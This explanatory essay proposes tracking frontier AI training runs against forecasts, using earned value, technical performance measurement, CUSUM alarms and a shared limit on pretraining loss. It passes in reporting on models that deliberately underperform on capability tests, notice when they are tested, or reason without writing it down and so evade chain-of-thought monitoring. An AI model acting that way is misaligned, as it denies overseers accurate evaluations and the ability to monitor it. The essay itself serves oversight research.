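# Quantitative progress tracking as a basis for pausing or continuing frontier training runs

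## Training runs, loss and earned value

Quantitative progress tracking means comparing measured progress on a large project with a plan, and acting when the two differ. Governments and engineering firms have managed weapons programmes, spacecraft and big construction jobs this way for decades. Some AI companies and researchers now want something similar for training frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. The question is whether measurements taken during a training run are enough to decide if it should continue.

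A model of this kind consists mostly of parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that determine what text it produces. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting these numbers, with a planned amount of computing and data, and it can last for months. In a pause, the company stops a run or delays its start, and may later let it go ahead.

### The stages of a run

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and is rewarded for outputs that score well. Kaplan says models learn during RL to solve science problems, write code and behave as "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistants, among other things.

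The leading companies publish little about how their training runs go. The fullest public records come from open projects such as *Olmo 3* (2025), which released every stage and checkpoint of its model's development. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Institute of Foundation Models, 2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi, published the logs, data and code behind six models. The largest has 375 billion parameters, and the record of its run shows what engineers monitor at production scale and when they step in.

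Pretraining consumes most of the computing, so the team settled its main choices with small experiments before the run. It fitted a rule for the learning rate (how far the parameters move at each step) across model sizes, and chose the mix of training text based on predicted benchmark scores at full scale. Trials on small models also led it to halve the planned amount of text per step.

At each step of pretraining, the model received 4,096 passages of 8,192 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one). At every position, it assigned a probability to each possible next token. The software compared these predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusted the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The 375-billion-parameter model trained for 450,000 steps on 15.1 trillion tokens, and the mix of text changed once, after step 210,000.

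The team then ran a shorter phase it calls mid-training. The objective stayed the same, but the team chose the 1.9 trillion tokens more carefully, including more long documents, reasoning and records of AI agents at work. Passages also grew from 32,000 tokens to 512,000 by the end.

For RL, the team trained five specialists from the same saved model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each specialist interacted with an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a program scored the outcome, and training reinforced behaviour that succeeded. The team then merged the specialists' parameters into one model, which took a few minutes, and finished with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked demonstrations. RL took 4.7 days and fine-tuning took 8.6 days.

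Other developers arrange this last part differently. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes it as standard to start with fine-tuning, then use RL and distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. In the earlier *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models with fine-tuning and RL, then used distillation in place of its previous mixed RL stage. This makes progress harder to track, because after pretraining a run can split into specialists that are later merged. A search specialist's test score does not establish how capable the merged model will be.

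### Checkpoints and logs

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through a run. Engineers can return to one when something breaks, or test it much as they would a finished model. The K2 Team's software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps (8.4 billion tokens) and cleared out older ones to save space, usually keeping one from every 5,000 steps for evaluation.

Training software records metrics much more often than it saves checkpoints. The basic metric is the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions, which is recorded at every step. Another is the gradient norm, the overall size of the correction computed from a batch of text. The loss should drift downward. A sudden jump, or spike, suggests that training has become unstable, so the team ran a monitor to catch spikes. Every 30 minutes, it applied two tests to the latest 35 minutes of losses. If ten consecutive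 steps all had a loss above 0.97 and the highest exceeded 1.2, the software resumed training from a checkpoint saved before the problem began. A looser test, with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 over five steps, only sent the engineers a notification.

Most restarts went back only to the latest checkpoint, but the team rolled the largest model back further 40 times during pretraining, 35 of them after a spike. The longest rollback discarded 4,217 steps. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, but over several attempts the loss spiked again at nearly the same step. The run got past that point after restarting from step 196,000. A little later, it restarted more than forty times from a single checkpoint. The team had deliberately allowed such loops because repeated failure at one step flags the checkpoint for an engineer, who then decides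 how far back to go.

There is no agreed definition of a spike. For its own count the K2 Team compared each loss with the run's recent history:

z = (loss − recent median) ÷ (1.4826 × median absolute deviation)

The median absolute deviation is the typical distance of recent losses from their median, over a window of 1% of the run, and any z above 5 counted as a spike. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, uses a simpler test, a loss more than 10% above the average of the preceding 50 updates, and records no spikes in the stretch of training it describes. Both tests compare the run with its own recent past, whereas a plan would supply a value fixed beforehand. The K2 Team found that the other logged number, the gradient norm, gave little advance warning of spikes. A high norm raised the odds of a spike only in the ten steps before it, so close that the rise may have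 been part of the spike itself.

The team tested the model's capabilities less often. After each stage of mid-training it ran ten benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It describes safety checks only at the end of the process, after training. The run's one automatic rule therefore guarded against malfunction, reacting when the loss was too high. A company worried about dangerous capabilities has the opposite concern, that a model predicts too well or scores too high on a test of those capabilities. Frontier developers have started to connect training with risk more directly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, cites preliminary evidence that an unreleased model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for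 frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

### Loss and perplexity

One proposal for pacing AI development rests on the loss, so it needs an exact definition. At each position in a text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the natural logarithm of p and reverse its sign. Then average over all N tokens:

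loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Raschka (2026) walks through the same calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and notes that the quantity is also commonly called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. Lower values mean better predictions. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the total, one given a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6, so confident mistakes raise the total most.

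Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 1.386, and their average, the loss, is 0.77. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15, which means that on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

For example, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.76 for one of OpenAI's models. This corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.14, which means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 47% on average (using the geometric mean). Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order because one rises whenever the other does, so *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats them as equivalent.

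Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as training a compressor. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p, so likely tokens get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes. Dividing the loss by ln 2 (0.693) converts it into bits per token, so a loss of 0.76 is about 1.1 bits. A model with a lower loss could compress the same text into a smaller file, and to do that it must have learned more of the text's regularities, whether in grammar, facts or reasoning.

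A loss value is hard to interpret without knowing what text it was measured on. In the K2-Horizon run, the training loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before a change of data and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it. The team had also discarded the optimiser's running statistics and restarted the learning rate from near zero, and it warns that the two levels are not directly comparable. By the end of mid-training, which used different text again and much longer passages, the loss was 0.41. Loss per token also depends on how the text is divided into tokens. The smallest K2-Horizon model has a smaller vocabulary, so the same passage is split into more tokens, each covering less text on average.

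To compare models over time, a company needs to measure their loss on a fixed body of text that it keeps out of training. In November 2026, OpenAI published losses for 13 models, measured on a held-out dataset from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR. This held-out loss differs from the training loss that a monitor reads every half hour.

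Even then it covers only part of a run. Pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan points out, so a model can become much better at writing software during RL while its pretraining loss stays the same. Raschka notes that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction rather than success at tasks, though he finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate. Loss can serve as a capability indicator, which shows what a model can do, but showing how likely a model is to cause harm through misuse or its own behaviour requires a separate risk indicator.

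### Earned value

Earned value management grew out of US defence contracting in the 1960s. The Department of Defense was buying missiles and aircraft under contracts that ran for years, and it could learn little from a contractor's spending about how much of the work was done. A firm that had spent 40% of its money might have finished half the job or a fifth of it. In 1967 the department began requiring contractors on its major systems to meet a set of management criteria. The current standard, EIA-748, developed from those criteria and contains 32 guidelines.

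*EVM Process*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), divides the method into thirteen activities, and the first six plan the project before any work starts. Managers break the project into smaller and smaller parts, put a named person in charge of each, and schedule and budget the parts. The smallest parts, called work packages, typically last four to six weeks. Adding up their budgets in schedule order gives the baseline, a curve showing the budgeted cost of the work that should be complete by each date. The curve is usually S-shaped because effort builds up slowly, levels off and then tapers. Money for surprises, often 5 to 10% of the contract, stays outside the baseline until a manager assigns it to a particular task.

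Managers also decide beforehand how to measure completed work. A short task may earn its whole budget when it is finished and nothing before then. A longer task may earn set shares of its budget at visible milestones. If the work has a physical unit, such as metres of cable or cubic metres of concrete, managers can count the units completed. GAO is wary of crediting value merely because time has passed, though this is sometimes unavoidable for activities like programme management. It advises a closer look when more than 15% of a budget is credited this way.

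Once work is under way, three numbers carry the method. The Project Management Institute's *Earned Value Management* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Planned value (PV) is the budgeted cost of the work that should be finished by now.
- Earned value (EV) is the budgeted cost of the work actually finished.
- Actual cost (AC) is what the project has spent to get there.

Suppose a contractor agrees to lay 100 kilometres of cable for $100 million, or $1 million per kilometre. The plan called for 40 kilometres by the review date, so planned value (PV) is $40 million. The crews have laid 32 kilometres, so earned value (EV) is $32 million. The contractor has spent $40 million, which is the actual cost (AC).

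| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost variance | EV − AC | −8 million dollars |
| Schedule variance | EV − PV | −8 million dollars |
| Cost performance index (CPI) | EV ÷ AC | 0.80 |
| Schedule performance index (SPI) | EV ÷ PV | 0.80 |
| Estimate at completion (EAC) | budget ÷ CPI | 125 million dollars |
| To-complete performance index | (budget − EV) ÷ (budget − AC) | 68 ÷ 60 = 1.13 |

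A CPI of 0.80 means that each dollar spent has bought 80 cents' worth of planned work, and an SPI of 0.80 means that the crews have done 80% of the work scheduled so far. An accountant who ignored EV would miss both shortfalls, because actual and planned spending are both 40 million.

The estimate at completion applies the present cost per kilometre to the whole project. Each kilometre has cost 1.25 million dollars so far, so a hundred will cost 125 million if the inefficiency lasts. GAO describes the estimate more generally, as the cost of the work already done plus an estimate for all the remaining work. If the contractor had a good reason to believe that the last 68 kilometres would cost a million each as planned, the total would be 108 million. The formula gives the default estimate, and anyone who proposes a different one has to justify it.

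The last row gives the efficiency needed to finish on budget. Work worth 68 million dollars remains and the contractor has 60 million left, so each dollar spent from now on must complete 1.13 dollars' worth of planned work. So far, each dollar has completed only 0.80 dollars' worth. The crews would have to become more than 40% more efficient for the rest of the job, and the Project Management Institute treats a gap of this sort as a sign that the target is probably out of reach without a real change of plan.

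CPI and SPI can diverge. In the Institute's example, a team planned $40,000 worth of work, completed $36,000 worth and spent $45,000. The CPI is again 0.80 but the SPI is 0.90, so the project is a little late and considerably over budget. The Institute interprets this as the team using resources faster than it produces results, which requires a different remedy from lateness alone.

### From a deviation to a review

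Each variance in the table is a deviation, the gap between a measured value and the baseline at the same point. Some deviation is normal. GAO notes that every programme carries risk and uncertainty, and asks managers to concentrate on the variances that threaten it most. Organisations therefore commonly set a tolerance in advance. With a tolerance of 10%, for example, a CPI of 0.95 would not prompt a review. The cable project's CPI of 0.80 would, and the manager responsible for the work that had fallen behind would have to explain the deviation.

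The Project Management Institute suggests that reviewers first check the data, because late invoices or optimistic progress reports can create or hide a deviation. They then look at the trend, since a single reading below 1.0 may be noise, while three in a row deserve investigation. Next, they state the cause plainly, which in the cable project might be rocky ground on one section or a permit that came through two months late. Finally, they decide whether to keep watching, correct the problem, take it to someone more senior or plan again, and they give someone a deadline for acting on the decision. If that person does nothing by the deadline, the matter moves up a level.

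Replanning changes the baseline. GAO says managers should update it promptly when a change in the contract or its funding makes the old plan meaningless, and should log every change. But if a manager keeps shifting the budget to match actual spending, the result is what GAO calls a "rubber baseline", which never shows a deviation.

Earned value also depends on which plan serves as the baseline. NASA had committed to having its Space Launch System rocket ready by November 2018, but the contractors' earned value reports measured progress against an internal goal of December 2017. GAO found that those reports did not readily show how the programme stood against the November 2018 date.

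In earned value management, managers investigate when a project exceeds a tolerance, and work normally continues while they do. Some proposals for AI training are stricter and set a limit on an indicator in advance, which a run may not pass until the company has met a stated condition.

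## The case for checking a run against a forecast

Companies that train frontier models already do much of what a controlled project requires, including running small trials, logging losses and testing models on benchmarks. But few publish, before a run starts, which results would require someone to decide whether to continue it.

The proposed commitment begins before training, when the company writes down the value it expects for each indicator at each planned checkpoint and how far a reading may stray from it. The company then runs the same tests at fixed intervals. If a reading strays too far, a named person must decide by a deadline whether to continue the run as planned, continue it with extra safeguards or pause it, and must record why.

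Checking a run against a forecast is appealing largely because the company chooses the tolerance before the run, when nobody knows which result will be inconvenient. Halfway through, the company has spent a great deal of money, other teams are waiting for the model, and a clever engineer can explain away almost any surprising score. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about preregistration in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), its account of practice among the leading developers. Writing down the methods and scoring criteria before testing begins helps to stop testers adjusting the criteria afterwards. The Forum adds that preregistration is sometimes undesirable in so young a field, because testers often discover the flaws in a test only by running it.

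A forecast also makes a score easier to interpret. Suppose a model gets 60% on a test of cyberattack skills midway through training. If the company had forecast 45%, give or take 5 points, it now knows that it misjudged the model and may have planned its security for a weaker one. The best argument for checking runs against forecasts is that a company can learn this without knowing what score would be dangerous.

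The routine need not take much effort either. Loss is easy to measure, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers can compare a new model with earlier ones on automated benchmarks within days. Deeper assessments, which look for the specific skills that would remove an obstacle to serious harm, take from a few days to a couple of weeks. A company can use the quicker measurements to decide when to run the deeper assessments. The Forum reports that some developers do roughly this. They watch perplexity or benchmark scores during training and test further if the results depart significantly from the pattern of earlier models. Unexpectedly low scores may also call for further testing, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming deliberately. As of April 2025, a few developers had begun to build dashboards that showed such indicators live, but this was not yet established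 practice.

*When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests* (Hillebrandt, 2023) proposes a more automatic version. A company with a new algorithm or dataset would first train a model with far less compute than the best existing model had used, then pause to measure its loss and practical skills. If this small model already did much better than the previous frontier model, the company could stop there. Otherwise it would continue training, testing at shorter and shorter intervals as it used more compute. Software would halt the run if it detected a sudden jump in performance, or if early results suggested that the model would far surpass existing ones.

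Project managers rarely halt a project, but a training run is easier to halt than work on a construction site. The company can resume later from a checkpoint, and the main drawbacks are idle hardware and lost time.

### What has to change

In *Acquiring Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a US Naval Postgraduate School study, Mun, Housel and colleagues (2020) compared earned value with two other methods for managing the Defense Department's AI purchases. They judged that managers could use earned value as normal for mature technologies and simple AI systems. For iterative development, where a team keeps building and revising prototypes, they recommended the other two methods. One assigns a value to what each process produces, and the other simulates risks and prices the options open to a manager.

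Mun and colleagues object to the baseline. Programmers cannot plan new software as precisely as a contractor can plan a warehouse, where the blueprints show how many bolts each beam needs and the contractor can work out how long each will take to fit. Planners of the Joint Tactical Radio System, a family of military radios, used lines of code to set the baseline, although the number of lines needed for one task varies greatly between programmers and programming languages. Requirements also change, and Mun and colleagues argue that the old baseline is then no longer a useful point of comparison. A project can look late and expensive because someone added a valuable feature. At Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military surveillance, the team refined its algorithm six times in about eight days.

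These cases are software projects for the armed forces. Pretraining a frontier model is much more orderly in one respect, because the company knows from the start how many tokens the model will process. This makes earned value easy to calculate, but earned value doesn't measure risk. At step 225,000 of 450,000, the largest K2-Horizon model was halfway through its main pretraining run. A manager could credit half the budget at that point and compare it with actual spending to find waste, such as the thousands of steps the team discarded in rollbacks. But earned value would be the same whether or not the model had become good at breaking into computer networks. AI companies' published testing rules rely on scores, computing and dates, not on earned value.

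A construction manager worries about falling behind schedule, but in a training run the greater worry is a model well ahead of forecast, because it may have skills for which the company has not prepared. The rest of the company hopes for this result, since it means a better model for the same money. The team may therefore have less incentive to investigate than a manager whose project is late, so the review has to be compulsory, and someone outside the team should run it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build models. It adds that the people who make the final decision typically have the authority to stop or continue training and formally accept the remaining risk.

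Finally, there is no agreed point at which a model is finished. The cable contractor in the earlier example had finished at 100 kilometres, but no document defines the full set of capabilities a frontier model should have, and a company can lengthen the run or add another stage of RL if the results look promising. An estimate at completion can therefore predict little besides the total cost. The company needs a different endpoint for its plan, such as the highest level of a capability for which it has adequate safeguards.

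### Technical performance measurement

Technical performance measurement, a method from systems engineering, fits better. Engineers track a property of the product itself, such as the mass of a spacecraft, the range of a missile or the power a radar consumes. They choose a parameter that could make the design unacceptable and set its limit. Then they draw a planned profile, which gives the value they expect at each review until delivery, with a tolerance around it. At each review they estimate the current value, by calculation early on and by weighing or testing real hardware later. They compare the estimate with the profile and project the parameter's final value. If the estimate is outside the tolerance or the projection is beyond the limit, they have to explain the difference and either correct the design or renegotiate the requirement.

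A hypothetical spacecraft must weigh no more than 1,000 kilograms. Designs tend to gain weight as engineers fill in the details, so the planned weight starts at 850 kilograms and rises to 950 at launch. At a review partway through, the planned weight is 880 kilograms, with a tolerance of 3%, or about 26 kilograms. The engineers' estimate is 925 kilograms, which is 75 below the limit but 45 above the plan, and therefore outside the tolerance.

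The projection depends on why the craft gained weight. If the cause was a single heavy component and the rest of the design grows as planned, another 70 kilograms will bring it to 995, just inside the limit. But the whole design may be growing faster than expected. The craft has gained 75 kilograms where the plan allowed 30, which is 2.5 times as much. If it keeps growing at that rate, the planned growth of 100 kilograms will become 250 and the craft will weigh 1,100, which is over the limit. The engineers have found this possible breach while they can still change the design.

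A training run can follow the same procedure. Capability, like mass, is expected to grow, but too much growth is a problem. The parameter might be loss on held-out text or a score on cyberattack tasks, the profile is the forecast for each checkpoint, and the limit is the level for which the company has safeguards.

The comparison is weaker in two ways. Engineers can calculate a mass limit from the rocket's lifting power, but no comparable calculation gives the benchmark score at which a model becomes dangerous. Engineers can also often reduce a rocket's weight, while a company would find it much harder to remove one skill from a trained model. Its usual remedy is to strengthen the safeguards around the model or stop training before the skill grows further.

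### Small deviations that add up

A tolerance applied to one reading at a time can miss a persistent drift. Suppose a company forecasts the held-out loss at every checkpoint, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 0.004. It sets the tolerance at two standard deviations, so any reading within 0.008 of the forecast passes. If five successive checkpoints each come in 0.006 below forecast, they all pass despite the consistent error.

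Factories have long used the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to catch this kind of drift. It keeps a running total of the misses, minus a small allowance at each step:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + forecast − measured loss − 0.002)

The allowance of 0.002 keeps ordinary small misses from adding up. The floor at zero keeps a series of checkpoints that score below the forecast from making the sum negative, which would hide a later jump in capability. The company also sets an alarm level, here 0.016, and holds a review when the sum passes it.

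| Checkpoint | Loss below forecast by | Outside the 0.008 tolerance? | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | No | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.006 | No | 0.008 |
| 3 | 0.006 | No | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.006 | No | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.006 | No | 0.020 |

Each checkpoint adds 0.004 to the sum, which is 0.006 minus the allowance. The sum equals the alarm level at the fourth checkpoint and passes it at the fifth.

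The strength of this alarm depends on whether the errors are independent. If each checkpoint's error is drawn independently from a bell curve, the average of five has a standard deviation of only about 0.0018, and an average miss of 0.006 in this direction would occur by chance in about one set of five in 2,500. But checkpoints from one run share a forecast, so if the company drew the entire curve slightly too high, the same error affects all five. If that shared error has a standard deviation of 0.004, about one run in 15 would come in below its forecast by this much.

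To tell these cases apart, the company needs records of how its forecast errors varied within earlier runs as well as between them. It could also shift the forecast to match the first checkpoint and look only for later drift. That would remove a shared error but also hide any real gain the model had made by then, which is the problem with GAO's "rubber baseline".

A loss 0.006 lower than forecast means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 0.6% higher in relative terms, on a geometric average. The alarm doesn't establish that the model is dangerous, but it justifies a closer look at what the model can do, and perhaps running the expensive tests earlier.

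### Pairing an alarm with a condition

A review still needs a basis for its decision. Researchers at SaferAI apply a scheme for this, drawn from practice in aviation, nuclear power and banking. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) credits the scheme to Campos and colleagues. A company first states its risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then chooses measurable proxies for the level of risk, called key risk indicators, and for how well its safeguards work, called key control indicators.

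Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own, and if it cannot, the company pauses development or deployment until it can. In an invented example, if a model completes 40% of a set of simulated network attacks, the company's filters must block at least 99% of attempts to get help with such attacks. Because a risk indicator can be just a capability score, the company also needs a model of how the capability would lead to harm, to justify the claim that blocking 99% keeps the risk within its tolerance. Stelling and colleagues also want the thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly.

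With such a pair in place, the reviewers know in advance what to check and what has to be true before the run continues. In earned value management, reviewers decide this after a deviation appears.

Companies had adopted little of this by late 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria based on the scheme. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions, including pauses. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less in practice. Still, an outsider could not have predicted from most of these documents which result would stop a run.

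### When companies test

Companies have gone further in scheduling tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found rules on the timing of evaluations in nine of twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. The triggers vary:

| Company | When it tests, under the policies METR quotes |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A comprehensive assessment when a model is at least 4 times ahead of the last one assessed, in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements |
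| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| Microsoft | During pretraining, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months |
| OpenAI | At a checkpoint during development, if forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release |
| Magic | Full dangerous-capability tests once a model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, at the end of a run |

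Effective compute is compute adjusted for better methods. A new algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute doubles effective compute. A rule based on multiples suits training because capabilities tend to improve with each multiplication of compute rather than each fixed addition. A run planned at ten times the effective compute of the last assessed model would reach the factor of four 40% of the way through, if the company kept the same methods throughout. The six-month rule covered improvements, such as fine-tuning, whose effect Anthropic could not yet express as an amount of compute.

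Magic's rule comes closest to a conditional limit. If a model passes the benchmark threshold before the company's dangerous-capability tests are ready, the company halts further development until they are. Most of the other rules set regular intervals for testing, as a controlled project would, but include no forecast of the results and no tolerance for deviations from it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The company runs early warning evaluations to see how close a model is to these levels. It also sets an alert threshold below each level, meant to flag that a model might reach the level before the next full assessment.

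The required gap between the alert threshold and the critical level depends on the pace of progress. If scores rise by 2 points a month, the company tests every three months, and the critical level is 60, the alert threshold must be 54 or lower. If progress doubles to 4 points a month, the company must lower the threshold to 48 or test every six weeks. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress reduces its safety buffer.

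When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold. This can be sound because an early threshold may have been too cautious. But it also lets the company change the threshold just after a model has crossed it, so outsiders would need to see each change and the reason for it.

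The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes evaluation points. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the text METR quotes, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points they define, for example by time, training compute or stage of development, and investigate further if the results warrant it. They carry out a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. They define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and continue development only if they find the risks acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they have to act before proceeding. That last duty is hard to fulfil without some kind of forecast, but the code leaves the choice of indicators, intervals and tolerances to the companies.

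### A rule based on faster progress than expected

Anthropic has since dropped the fourfold trigger. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and a page that Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December still lists it as current. Under the policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses when a model is significantly more capable or poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The reports cover models in public use and the riskier ones in internal use, so they would cover a checkpoint from partway through a run only if the company had already put it into public or internal use.

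The same policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research is much closer to a check against a forecast, and it rightly treats faster progress as the warning sign. Anthropic considers the threshold met if, among other possibilities, overall capabilities improve at twice both the rate it would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling.

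In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, and because the gains multiply, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold. This is a wide tolerance, since a company progressing at 1.9 times the normal rate would gain about 65-fold in a year and still be within it.

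The rule had its first serious use in November 2026, and those who applied it disagreed about the result. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. On 6 November, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from a related METR investigation that the acceleration threshold had already been crossed. Anthropic's prospectus had said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain", but the next day it amended the prospectus to say that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging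 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based the amendment on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

The statements are compatible, since some concern particular models and others the company's pace. But the baseline is the rate of progress that would have occurred without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and the policy does not specify a single index for measuring it. An engineer checking a spacecraft's mass, by contrast, can weigh it and compare the result with the planned figure for that day. To apply a rule like this one to a training run, a company would need to choose the index and write down the expected values before the run starts.

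## The case for a shared limit on pretraining loss

A company can use a forecast to tell when its own run departs from plan, but its competitors may have very different plans or none. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and would then agree on a further limit. Better models have lower losses, so a run crosses a limit when its loss falls below it.

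### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki thinks the techniques used to give AI particular abilities mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. In Raschka's similar account, pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply what it knows. If they are right, a limit on how well a model predicts text also restricts the intelligence and knowledge available to every later stage.

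Pachocki argues for acting soon because he thinks progress could jump once AI helps to design pretraining algorithms. According to DoNews' *困惑度，为什么成了衡量RSI进度的“度量衡”？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on his essay, he expects this well before AI can replace human researchers, the milestone people usually ask about. He cites mathematics as a precedent. OpenAI had tried its models on open problems for more than a year before groundbreaking results began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Deep learning relies more on experiments, but its researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

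He also expects today's safety methods to work less well as loss falls. Audits of a model's behaviour would become less reliable, and models would more often recognise when someone was testing or training them. One of the main safeguards now is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Pachocki cites a successor to this monitoring as an example of a milestone.

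There is some evidence that lower loss weakens chain-of-thought monitoring. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects results in which models built on lower-loss base models could do more work without writing down their reasoning. Someone reading such a model's chain of thought may miss part of what led to its answer. This is a good reason to tie a loss limit to monitoring in particular, since the same fall in loss may make models both more capable and harder to monitor.

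### OpenAI's loss series

With the proposal, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models (models after pretraining but before RL) on the held-out sample of the company's own code. OpenAI had kept these losses private. He acknowledged that they show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, then gave a figure for one of his company's models on the same test.

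| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.5 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| The model behind the first groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further large changes | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

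The last two columns are calculated from the loss, and the percentages are geometric averages. The losses are close together, but *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) links successive drops in loss to fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and thinks developers may not be testing for them yet.

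The loss has fallen very unevenly. It fell by only 0.025 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, then by 0.110 between February and November 2026. Cotra and Denain, with their METR colleague Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A company could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the later rate, but would need almost three years at the earlier one. The time companies have to agree on a limit therefore depends on which rate holds.

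Pachocki attributes the acceleration mainly to years of research and investment in computing and less to automation, though he says AI contributed substantially to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that solving the problem in early 2026 let it apply two years of ordinary research at once, along with unused computing power. gw doesn't claim that this is certain, but considers it the hypothesis that other explanations must improve on. If it is right, the faster rate may last only until OpenAI has caught up. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to separate the effect of larger runs from that of better methods. A limit would apply whatever the cause, but the cause affects how soon a company would reach it.

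### Why use loss

Loss is a single number that companies already compute for every run. It also distinguishes models long after a benchmark would stop doing so. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark no longer separates models once they all get nearly everything right. Loss has a floor too, because even an expert can't predict some details of any text, such as the name a programmer picks for a variable, but nobody knows exactly where that floor is. OpenAI's test still distinguishes its 2026 models from one another and from GPT-3.5.

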